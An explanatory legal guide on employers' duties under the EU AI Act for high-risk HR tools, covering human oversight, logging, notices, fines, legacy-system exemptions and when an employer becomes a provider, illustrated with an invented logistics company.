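The speed and hour of the reply suggest that nobody read Elena's application. Under Article 22, if Kestrel claims that automatic rejection was necessary for entering into a contract, it must let a recruiter reconsider her application. If it cannot show that the rejection was necessary, and no other exception applies, the rejection was unlawful. Elena can also complain to the data protection authority, which may fine Kestrel or order it to change its process. A recruiter who reads her CV may still prefer someone else.

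For the discrimination claim, Elena could use Kestrel's explanation of her score to show that the ranker penalises career breaks. She would also need evidence that this disadvantages women, such as national statistics on parental leave or Kestrel's own figures. Kestrel would then have to justify the deduction, which would be difficult if a three-year break has little bearing on someone's ability to supervise a shift. Belgian law allows a successful claimant a lump sum of six months' gross pay, or three months' if the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway.

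If a recruiter had read Elena's whole application and rejected her for his own reasons, Article 22 would probably not apply. She could still ask for her data and claim discrimination if the low score had influenced him.

Elena should ask for her data first, because her other claims depend largely on what she learns. If she writes on 18 November, Kestrel must answer by 18 December, or by 18 February if it can justify an extension. If she waits that long to claim discrimination, she could lose the claim in some countries. In Germany, for instance, a rejected applicant normally has two months from the rejection to demand compensation, so she might have to claim before she sees her score.

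## What employers must do from 2 December 2027

From 2 December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk HR tool must follow Article 26 of the AI Act as well as the data protection, equality and labour laws that already bind it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the article's twelve paragraphs, some of which concern only the police or public authorities. The article sets out employers' duties but mostly does not specify how to prove compliance. It requires employers to keep the system's logs, but the other records suggested below are practical advice.

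In July the European Union required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 26, but it set no deadline.

Suppose Kestrel Logistics replaces its CV ranker in January 2028 with a product that first came onto the market that month. The examples below use this new ranker because the Act exempts many older tools.

### Following the supplier's instructions

An employer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that its staff use the tool according to the provider's instructions. Those instructions must cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and the data and human oversight it requires. Few recruiters will read them before opening a vacancy, so HR has to turn them into tool settings and working rules.

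Suppose the instructions limit Kestrel's ranker to warehouse and driving jobs, and to CVs in Dutch, French, Polish or English. Kestrel could disable the ranker for all other jobs and send CVs in other languages straight to a recruiter. A reminder in the staff handbook would be weaker, because a busy recruiter could still use the ranker to rank applicants for a finance job.

Kestrel could show that it has complied by keeping a dated copy of the instructions, a list matching each instruction to the setting or rule that implements it, and an export of the settings. It should check all three after each software update, since the supplier may change the instructions too.

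### Appointing people who can overrule the tool

The employer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It may organise this oversight as it likes, as long as it carries out the measures the provider has indicated. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that these people can understand its limits, interpret its results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system.

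A recruiter who needs a director's permission to interview a low-scoring applicant lacks authority. Giving a recruiter three hours for 180 applications, or one minute each, is too little support.

Good evidence would include the names of the overseers and their deputies, their training records, and a written rule that they may depart from a score without asking permission. Kestrel should also record how much time the overseers have, how often they overrule the ranker, and why.

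### Checking the data the employer controls

An employer that controls the tool's input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Employers control these data to varying degrees. Kestrel writes the job requirements and decides which documents the ranker receives, but it has no influence over the data the supplier used to train the original model.

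Kestrel would have more control if it adjusted the ranker using records of its past hires. If those records came only from the Belgian warehouse, they might not represent applicants in Poland. Kestrel would control the punctuality records for a new shift planner, and a broken time clock at one site could make everyone there look late.

An employer can document these checks in a table that lists each type of data, its source, the person responsible for it and the date of the last check. The table should also record errors and corrections. A tool can treat people unfairly even when its data are clean, so the employer still has to monitor the tool's results.

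### Monitoring the tool and reporting problems

The employer must monitor the tool based on its instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider, which must also track the product's performance. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Employers could use the template to see what data providers are likely to request.

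Two situations call for more than routine monitoring:

- **A risk.** If the employer has reason to think that the tool, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights beyond an acceptable degree, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
- **A serious incident.** The employer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the provider's own reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the employer.

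The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, as well as injuries and power cuts. The ban on discrimination in recruitment is one of those rules. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, so it would be risky for an employer to argue that one unfair rejection is too minor to count.

Suppose the new ranker passes 25% of men and 15% of women over ten vacancies. Kestrel should suspend it and notify the supplier and the authority, unless it can quickly show that a justified requirement, such as a lorry licence, explains the difference. A reason to suspect an unacceptable risk is enough to act on, even if no court has found discrimination.

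Reporting could hurt Kestrel because it gives the authority evidence that an equality body could later obtain and that might help rejected applicants. But an employer that does not report commits a separate breach of Article 26, and its own monitoring figures would show when it first knew.

The employer should therefore keep its monitoring schedule, the results, copies of any notices and a short record of each decision not to report. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

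### Keeping the logs

A high-risk system automatically logs events while it runs. The employer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, may set a different period.

Six months will often be too short for HR. If Kestrel rates a worker in January 2028 and uses that rating for a promotion decision in December, it could have deleted the January log in July. It should keep the log until the worker can no longer challenge the promotion decision. But under data protection law, an employer may not keep personal data longer than it needs them. Kestrel should write down why it chose each tool's retention period.

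A good test is to try to retrieve the score, the software version and the reviewer's name for a decision made five months ago. The automatic log may contain only the score and the version, so Kestrel would have to record the reviewer and the reasons itself.

### Telling workers and applicants

Before an employer uses a high-risk tool at the workplace, it must inform both the workers' representatives and the affected workers. A company without a works council must still inform its workers. The duty also covers a trial on real shifts, because the employer is already using the tool.

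Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives, but not to get their consent or negotiate with them. Where national or EU law sets a procedure for informing workers, the employer must follow it, and some national laws give representatives much stronger rights. To prove that it complied, Kestrel could keep a dated copy of the notice in each language its workers read, a list of recipients and the minutes of its meeting with the representatives.

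Article 26(11) separately requires employers to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. This duty covers applicants as well as workers, and it applies even if a recruiter makes every final decision. A notice on Kestrel's application page could read: "We use an AI system to compare your CV with the job requirements. It gives recruiters a score, and a recruiter decides whom to invite." Kestrel should save each version of the notice with the dates when applicants saw it.

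Article 26(11) does not specify when people must receive this information. The safest time is before they apply, when they can still ask for an alternative or add something to their CV. Early notice is harder to give when a sourcing tool scores people on professional networks who have never heard of the employer. Read literally, the duty covers everyone the tool assesses, including those the recruiter never contacts. Data protection law already requires most employers to inform such people within a month, and the same message could fulfil both duties.

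Employers must also use the provider's information when they carry out a data protection impact assessment, and they must cooperate with the authorities. If the employer is a public authority, it must register its use of a high-risk system in the EU database, and it may not use a system that the provider has not registered there.

### Whether people correct a biased tool

Article 26 relies heavily on human oversight, and two experiments published in 2025 suggest that people are poor at correcting biased recommendations.

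In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations, in 1,526 scenarios. The CVs were of similar quality, but names and memberships suggested whether each candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. For some choices, participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, which the researchers had programmed to favour a particular group or none.

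Participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates when they used no AI or received unbiased recommendations. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations even though they considered them poor or unimportant. Participants who took a test of their unconscious associations before screening were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and job status.

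The second experiment gives little support for the idea that experienced recruiters might do better than the first experiment's participants, who had no real vacancy to fill and no colleagues to answer to. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair.

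The professionals were equally likely to follow both systems, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made without AI showed less gender bias but still reflected participants' own prejudices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.

Both experiments undermine the assumption that a person who can reject a biased recommendation will do so. But they took place in artificial settings, and neither shows how a trained team would perform after months with the same tool. They also do not show that oversight is useless against other errors, such as a CV the software has misread.

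Part of the difficulty is that bias often shows only in the pattern of many decisions. A recruiter who sees one woman with a score of 52 cannot tell whether the ranker gives women lower scores in general. An employer that wants effective oversight therefore needs more than a recruiter's signature:

- Recruiters should form and record their own view of an application before they see the score.
- Someone should regularly compare results across groups and have the power to stop the tool.
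- Written rules should explain when to overrule a score, and managers should not penalise recruiters who do so.
- The employer should test whether its recruiters ever disagree with the tool for good reason.

Kestrel could run such a test in an afternoon. Suppose its recruiters reviewed 400 applications that the ranker had placed below the cut-off and invited two applicants, or 0.5%. Kestrel then picks 40 of these applications at random and gives them, with the scores removed, to recruiters who have not seen them. If these recruiters would invite six, or 15%, the original reviewers were probably deferring to the ranker. A sample of 40 gives only a rough estimate, but the difference is large enough to justify changing the process.

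Hiding the score at first takes extra time and removes some of the benefit of buying a ranker. Kestrel could limit both drawbacks by hiding the score only for a random share of applications and for those close to the cut-off. It could also choose a fairer tool, since the Joint Research Centre's participants followed the fair system as readily as the discriminatory one.

Article 14 requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An on-screen warning may satisfy that requirement without changing what recruiters do. An employer that knows its recruiters almost never overrule the ranker would struggle to argue that a warning and a signature amount to competent oversight.

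### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. The only other deployers covered, according to the law firm Freshfields, are those using tools that assess creditworthiness or that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

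Most private employers are in none of these groups, even if their HR tools are high-risk. Some guides suggest otherwise. One on agentliability-eu.pages.dev lists employment among the contexts where deployers need the assessment and cites Article 26(9) for the duty. But Article 26(9) is about data protection impact assessments, and Article 27 does not extend the duty to every employer with a high-risk tool.

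Whether an employer must carry out an assessment depends mainly on what kind of organisation it is. A city council must assess a CV ranker that Kestrel could use without an assessment. A bank must assess its credit-scoring system but normally doesn't have to assess its hiring tool, because only the credit-scoring system is on the list.

Private organisations that provide public services are harder to identify. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page links them to tasks in the public interest and gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A private hospital or school would therefore probably need an assessment. Article 27 covers the organisation's high-risk systems in general, except those for critical infrastructure, so this would probably include a tool for hiring accountants, even though the organisation could argue that the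 tool has nothing to do with its public service.

Kestrel is an ordinary logistics company, so it would not need an assessment. Its position would be less clear if it won a contract to deliver meals for a city's social services. The recital expressly includes private companies that provide public services, though Kestrel could argue that the city provides the service and Kestrel only delivers the meals. Kestrel should therefore ask the authority or do the assessment.

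The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the tool, whom it may affect and what harm it could cause. It must also describe how humans will oversee the tool and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

In July, the European Union reduced the paperwork for the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 by letting organisations refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap. The AI Office must develop a template questionnaire that allows this, including an automated version. A private employer not covered by Article 27 could use the template voluntarily, for instance to prepare for questions from its works council.

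### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

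The legal opinion *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), written for the Austrian social affairs ministry, calls the Article 86 right to an explanation the Act's only individual right for affected people in the strict sense. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025), a lawyer's conference presentation, takes the same view and gives 2 August 2026 as the date this right takes effect. Both works predate the amending regulation, and lawyers can now read the law in two ways.

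#### The case that the right already applies

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because it is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, states that the general start date has not changed and that the amendment postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system.

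The reasons for the delay also fit Article 86 poorly. The legislature cited missing standards and delays in setting up authorities, but an employer can tell an applicant why it rejected her without either standards or authorities in place. The applicant's lawyer could add that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes recruitment tools.

#### The case that the right must wait

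Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems on the Annex III list, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed. Wendehorst and Dorffner reason similarly about the exceptions in Article 6(3). They conclude that people have no right to an explanation if the provider's system qualifies for one, because Article 86 still requires a high-risk system. On that view, nobody can apply Article 86 without the classification rules.

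The article's position in Chapter IX is also weak evidence of what the legislature wanted. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that Parliament added the right late in the original negotiations, and they agree with commentators who think it belongs near Article 26. If it had been there, the legislature would have postponed it with the rest.

Article 111(2) exempts existing systems, and its wording covers the whole Act. Employers could therefore also argue that Article 86 cannot yet apply to any tool they use today, because all of these tools came onto the market before the cut-off date. Read literally, though, the exemption would also free these employers from the literacy duty, which the legislature probably did not intend. A court might therefore limit the exemption to the high-risk chapter.

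The second reading is stronger, mainly because of the missing classification. SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide is inconclusive because high-risk HR tools could be one of the "certain system categories" whose rules the legislature postponed. An employer can avoid the dispute by answering any request it receives in 2027. If software alone made the decision, the applicant already has a right to an explanation under the GDPR.

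#### What the right will add

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right. In that ruling, the Court of Justice treated a decisive score as an automated decision.

They still see a role for it where a person makes a real decision with a tool's help. In their view, Article 86 covers any use of a high-risk system that could materially influence the result. An employer could object that the Act's preamble refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output, and that its recruiter gave the score little weight. But the employer could not avoid the duty by claiming it had used a high-risk tool only for a minor task.

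Suppose Elena applies to Kestrel again in March 2028. This time a recruiter sees her score of 52, reads her whole application and rejects her. An adequate explanation might be: "An AI system gave your application 52 points out of 100, mainly because of your three-year career break. Our recruiter saw this score but also read your application. She rejected it because the job requires experience of night shifts, which you did not mention."

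BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Elena could use this explanation to challenge her rejection by pointing out that she supervised night shifts in her last job, or by asking whether the score had put the recruiter off. If the employer had said only that "several factors" led to the rejection, she would have nothing specific to contest.

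### How high the fines can be

Article 99(4) sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 26. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two. In July the European Union extended this lower maximum to small mid-caps, which are companies too large to count as medium-sized enterprises. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, describes them as having fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover.

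The examples in this table are invented.

| Employer | Employees | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine for breaching Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small haulier | 40 | €8 million | €240,000 | €240,000 |
| Kestrel | 600 | €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| Kestrel after expanding | 900 | €160 million | €4.8 million | €15 million |
| Retail group | 20,000 | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

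Kestrel's maximum fine would more than quadruple if it outgrew the small mid-cap category, although its turnover would rise by only a third. Actual fines must be proportionate, and authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the employer tried to limit the harm. Member states can also provide for warnings and other measures instead of fines.

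The relief for small mid-caps does not cover banned practices. The maximum fine for those is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, and only small and medium-sized enterprises get the lower figure. Kestrel could therefore be fined up to €35 million for reading applicants' emotions from their faces, almost ten times its maximum for breaching Article 26. The maximum fine for giving an authority false or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, and small mid-caps do get the lower figure for this offence.

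Articles 27 and 86 are not in the list in Article 99(4). If a city council skips its fundamental rights impact assessment, or an employer refuses to explain a decision, the penalty depends on national law. Each member state also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a public employer may face no fine.

The European Union gave the AI Office wider powers over the few employers it supervises directly. These include companies that hire staff with a system built on their own general-purpose AI model. The AI Office can fine them up to the Article 99(4) maximum for breaching any applicable provision, including provisions that Article 99(4) doesn't list. It can also impose daily payments until a company complies.

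### Which national authorities are ready

Member states have made uneven progress in appointing their market surveillance authorities. The European Commission reported around May 2026 that they had still not finished, although the original deadline was August 2025.

Several countries acted early to set up supervision of the Act. Denmark passed its law first and put its Agency for Digital Government in charge from August 2025. Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency in autumn 2025, and Finland's supervision law took effect in January 2026, with the transport and communications agency Traficom as coordinator. Spain has an agency that deals only with AI, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur already advises companies on the Act.

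Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies. That may bring in sector specialists, but an employer there has to find out which body is responsible for HR tools. Every country must also name a single point of contact, and the Commission publishes a list of them. Kestrel could start with that list to find the authorities for its Belgian and Polish warehouses.

A country may appoint an authority that lacks staff who can examine a CV ranker. If a country has no working authority in December 2027, employers there will still have to comply with Article 26, but they may have nobody to report a serious incident to. In that case, they should inform the provider, suspend the tool if necessary and keep a record of their attempts to notify the authority.

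Supervision will be slower for some widely used products. If a national authority suspects a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises, it must ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

Applicants and workers can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt whether this should be called a legal remedy. A rejected applicant who wants compensation will still have to rely on data protection or equality law, and may use the employer's Article 26 records as evidence.

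## Tools already in use and contracts with suppliers

An employer that already uses a high-risk HR tool may never have to follow the rules that start on 2 December 2027. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that reached the EU market or entered service before that date is covered by the Act only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless. The exemption has no end date for private employers, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

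### Which systems are exempt

The article refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", although parts of that chapter already apply. Commentators read this as the postponed start date. BDS Bayern's *Die KI-Verordnung nach dem KI-Omnibus* (2026), a guide for Bavarian companies, gives 2 December 2027 as the cut-off for Annex III systems. SZA's *Mandanteninformation KI Omnibus*, a law firm's client note, also treats the cut-off and the postponed start date as aligned.

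A supplier places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU as part of its business, whether or not it charges for it. A system can also qualify for the exemption by being put into service, which includes first use by the company that built it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains both terms. CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or commented on the paper's series. A ranking tool sold only in the United States until January 2028 would therefore not be exempt, but a promotion model that a bank built itself would be exempt if the bank was using it by 1 December 2027.

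Changes made before the cut-off do not count, so a supplier could rebuild its whole product in November 2027, sell the new version to one customer that month and still benefit.

One sale is enough because the European Union explains in recital 39 of the amending regulation that once a supplier has lawfully marketed one unit of a "type and model", it may keep selling units after the cut-off, as long as the design stays the same. When the Commission proposed this, the law firm Cooley (2025), in *EU AI Act*, called it a significant departure from the approach for hardware. Makers of physical products normally have to meet the rules in force when they market each item, even if they have sold the same model for years.

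The exemption helps public employers less. A city council that bought a CV ranker in 2026 must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes the software. It is less clear whether that deadline applies to a company using a ranker that its supplier also sells to councils. The literal wording covers every deployer of a system "intended to be used by public authorities", including private ones. But lawmakers justified the deadline on grounds of public accountability, in the text on the European Commission's *Recital 177* page, so a private employer has a good argument that the deadline does not apply to it.

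### Whether employers benefit as well as suppliers

The exemption covers "operators" of high-risk systems. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which lawyers wrote and Microsoft promoted, explains that this term includes providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. BDS Bayern also tells companies that the exemption benefits both providers and deployers.

The employer's reading is much stronger. The next sentence of Article 111(2) refers separately to "providers and deployers", so the lawmakers evidently chose the broader word on purpose. A worker's lawyer could point out that recital 39 begins with the need to give providers more time and mentions only the provider's duties after a significant change, but a recital cannot narrow the article it explains.

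But if the supplier changes the design significantly, the Act starts to apply to all operators of the changed system, including an employer that neither asked for nor knew about the change.

Lawyers disagree more about whether to read the exemption literally, as lifting every duty except the bans. IT-Planungsrat's *Prüfschema für die Übergangsregeln der KI-VO* (2025), a checklist by a German government AI team, accepts the literal reading but calls the result somewhat odd, because less risky systems would have more duties than high-risk ones. On that reading, an AI interviewer from 2026 would not have to tell candidates that it is AI, but a chatbot that explains the leave policy would.

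CMS describes the exemption more narrowly, as relief from the high-risk rules in Chapter III. That reading better fits the lawmakers' aim of avoiding disruption to the market, since a one-line notice on a chatbot would not disrupt it. An employer would save little by relying on the literal reading, so it should keep up its staff training and its notices to candidates.

The exemption covers only high-risk systems. The German digital industry association Bitkom has argued that it must also cover other systems, because those with lower risks deserve at least as much relief. The IT-Planungsrat rejects this as contrary to the law's clear wording and notes that the duties for such systems are too light to need a transition period.

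### What counts as a significant change

The Act does not define "significant change", but according to Recital 177 it is equivalent in substance to the defined term "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. Changes that result from a system learning in use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and assessed them in advance.

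This definition does not fit exempt tools well. They never had to undergo a conformity assessment, so no official document shows which changes the supplier had planned. A strict authority could conclude that every change affecting accuracy or bias was unplanned. A supplier could reply that its own dated development plan should be accepted instead.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, written before the amendment passed, argues that the test for the exemption is not identical to the test for substantial modification. The law firm says the exemption depends on the system's original design, so the criteria for substantial modification are a guide but do not apply exactly. Recital 177 gives more support to the view that the two tests are the same.

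Most of the changes in this table come from Schnurr, who thinks the last two are likely to be substantial if made together and leaves open whether the middle three are.

| Change after 2 December 2027 | Significant? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier repairs a security flaw | Almost certainly not | Applicants' results stay the same |
| The employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings | Probably not | The original design allows it |
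| The employer uses the ranker for all jobs, not only entry-level ones | Uncertain | It depends on the purpose the supplier described |
| The supplier retrains the ranker on the past year's applications | Uncertain | The data are of the same kind, but results for some groups may shift |
| The supplier adds analysis of video interviews | Probably | The tool gains a new function and a new kind of data |
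| The employer also uses the ranker for promotions | Probably | The tool gains a second high-risk purpose |

The last row reflects a difference between Article 111(2), which mentions only changes in design, and Recital 177, which also mentions changes in intended purpose. An employer that started using an exempt hiring tool on its existing staff without altering the software could rely on the article's wording, but would risk a dispute.

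### Tools that run on a changing language model

Many newer HR tools send job applications to another company's large language model, and suppliers replace that model when a better one appears. The biggest uncertainty in the exemption is whether such a tool can stay "unchanged" for long.

A supplier would argue that a new model is routine maintenance because the tool keeps the same purpose, screens and instructions, and only one component is newer. Schnurr wants routine updates generally to stay outside the rules, because suppliers might otherwise avoid improving their products. EU guidance on product law also treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

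The supplier's argument is weak on that last condition. The model in a CV ranker does the ranking, so a new model can change who gets an interview, how accurate the scores are and how the tool treats different groups. The high-risk requirements address all of these matters. Schnurr discusses a supplier that swaps the language model in a screening tool and significantly changes the tool's accuracy. He concludes that the answer depends on whether the supplier anticipated the change in its original assessment. An exempt tool usually has no such assessment.

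An employer should assume that a new model is a significant change unless the supplier can show that results barely differ. Kestrel Logistics could ask its supplier to run 200 invented applications through both versions. Suppose the old model passes 44 and the new one 46, but 10 applications that used to pass now fail and 12 that used to fail now pass. The outcome has changed for 22 of the 200 applications, or 11%, which is probably too many to treat the new version as the same ranker.

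A series of minor updates can also add up to a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the authorities could check for this periodically, though he acknowledges that doing so would create extra work. The Commission has planned guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list published on IPEX, an information platform for the EU's parliaments. In June 2026, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming.

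### One CV ranker, three dates

Suppose a supplier first sold its CV ranker in the EU in March 2026, and Kestrel bought it that summer.

If Kestrel keeps the ranker and the supplier only repairs faults, Kestrel and the supplier both stay exempt after 2 December 2027. Kestrel does not have to meet the deployers' duties in Article 26 in 2028 or 2035, though data protection and equality law still apply in full.

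On 6 March 2028 the supplier replaces the language model, and the rankings change noticeably. Kestrel's exemption probably ends that day. The supplier should have completed a conformity assessment before releasing the update, and Kestrel needs trained overseers and must notify its workers and applicants before it uses the new version. They get no second transition period. If Kestrel learns of the change two weeks later, it has already been in breach for two weeks. Kestrel would still be exempt if the supplier had released the same model in November 2027.

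Brandt Foods, another invented company, wants a cheap ranker in June 2028, and the supplier still offers the 2026 version. Under recital 39, Brandt can buy and use it without the high-risk duties, because the date that counts is that of the first sale, in March 2026. But Brandt would be relying heavily on a recital. Article 111(2) covers systems "that have been placed on the market" before the cut-off, and a rejected applicant could argue that Brandt's copy was not among them. A court would probably follow the recital, since lawmakers added it to settle this question. It would be less likely to if the supplier had adapted the ranker to Brandt's data, because Brandt's version might no longer have the same design.

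### The case for and against relying on the exemption

CMS calls the rule for further units a "strategically valuable opportunity" to gain time for scaling and product roll-out, but warns companies not to delay their compliance work. Microsoft, which promoted the guide, sells AI systems and has an obvious interest in the point. Still, the exemption is lawful, and lawmakers intended it to let companies keep using the systems they already have. An employer with a stable tool that it plans to retire in 2029 has little reason to build a full compliance programme for it.

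For most other tools, the exemption is a poor basis for planning. The employer does not control the event that ends it and would have to prove, perhaps years later, when the tool was first sold and what its design was at the cut-off. An unchanged design also keeps its faults, and an employer that declines a fairer version to stay exempt would have trouble explaining that choice in a discrimination case. A supplier that rents a language model from another developer may be unable to keep the design unchanged if that developer withdraws the old version.

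An employer that does want to rely on the exemption needs a record of the design as it stood at the cut-off. SRD Rechtsanwälte recommends documenting:

- the data the system uses in training and in operation
- its typical inputs and outputs, with anonymised examples
- its decision thresholds and business purposes
- its technical set-up and training methods.

Kestrel can record the thresholds and purposes itself but needs the supplier for most of the rest. The law firm advises companies to review and document every change after the cut-off, including those that seem minor.

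### How an employer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, an employer can take on the provider's much heavier duties without writing any software. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the amended text, which lists three ways this can happen:

- The employer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
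- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose Kestrel buys a high-risk ranking tool in 2028 and presents it to applicants as "Kestrel Match". Kestrel becomes the provider, even though the software is unchanged. Article 25 allows a contract to allocate the duties differently, so Kestrel could agree with the supplier that the supplier will keep doing the technical work. Such a contract is less certain to stop an authority from holding Kestrel responsible, so it is simpler to leave the supplier's name on the product.

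Lawyers disagree about whether rebranding an exempt tool ends its exemption. The legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst has recommended ending the exemption after any of the events in Article 25, which include rebranding. The IT-Planungsrat would keep the exemption after rebranding, arguing that a new logo does not increase the risk. Its view is closer to the wording of Article 111(2), which requires a change in design for the exemption to end.

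An employer that modifies an AI tool it has bought can become a provider under the Act. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then feeds in performance reviews and attendance records to assess staff for promotion, and adds a function that analyses video recordings. The retailer has probably become a provider and would have to put the modified system through a new conformity assessment.

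Article 25 is among the postponed provisions, so none of this can happen before 2 December 2027.

### A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank CVs

Suppose a recruiter at Kestrel uploads 40 CVs to the company's general chatbot in February 2028 and asks for the ten best. The supplier markets the chatbot for office work and excludes hiring, so the system was not high-risk before, and nobody has changed any code.

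CMS considers a company "just" a deployer if its recruiter uses Microsoft Copilot to translate or summarise CVs and then assesses each candidate herself. In Schnurr's example, a company connects a general chatbot to a recruiting tool. The tool sends the chatbot job descriptions and CVs with a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chatbot a new purpose. CMS is slightly more cautious about a company whose team builds a ranking agent in Copilot Studio, writing that the company "may potentially" become a provider.

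Kestrel's recruiter falls between the two. Kestrel could be treated as a provider because ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose and Article 25 does not require a technical change. It would also be strange if a company could avoid the rules by retyping the prompt each time instead of saving it.

The counterargument is that one employee's request is not obviously a company decision to change a product's purpose. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's documents, and Kestrel has written no such documents. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general chatbots into providers, which he thinks could conflict with the Act's proportionate approach.

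The most important factor should be how deliberate the practice is. A single request that breaks company policy looks like misuse. If the HR manager circulates a standard prompt and recruiters use it for every vacancy, Kestrel has in effect built a CV ranker and would struggle to deny it. It would then need technical documentation, a risk management system and a conformity assessment for a model it cannot inspect. Few employers could manage that, so the sensible policy is to forbid recruiters from ranking or scoring candidates with general chatbots, and to give them a purpose-built tool if they need one. The policy is worth adopting now because data protection and equality law already apply to such rankings.

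An employer that adopted the practice before the cut-off might claim the exemption by arguing that it had put its own high-risk system into service in time. That claim could easily fail, because the chatbot's supplier is likely to replace the model within months.

AI agents make it harder to determine who is responsible. If a manager tells an agent to "fill the night-shift vacancy" and the agent scores the applicants without being told to, no person has chosen the high-risk purpose. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 does not suit such systems and asks for guidance on whether the agent's provider or the company using it should be responsible.

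### What the original supplier owes the new provider

When an employer becomes the provider of a system, the original supplier stops being its provider but must help the employer. The European Union spelled out this duty in July. Where relevant, the supplier must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing, though it can still protect its trade secrets. A supplier that breaches the duty now risks the same maximum fine as an employer that breaches Article 26.

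A supplier can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. Kestrel's chatbot supplier has done this by ruling out the chatbot's use in hiring, so it would probably have no such duty to Kestrel. The supplier of a CV ranker could not avoid the duty this way, because its product is already high-risk.

Schnurr notes that the Act does not specify where such a restriction must appear, or whether the supplier must back it with technical barriers. Separately, Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. That article has no matching exclusion for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. If Kestrel built its own ranker on a language model, it could argue that the model's supplier must sign such an agreement even if the supplier's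 terms forbid high-risk use. The supplier would reply that this makes the exclusion pointless. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for these agreements.

### What to put in the contract

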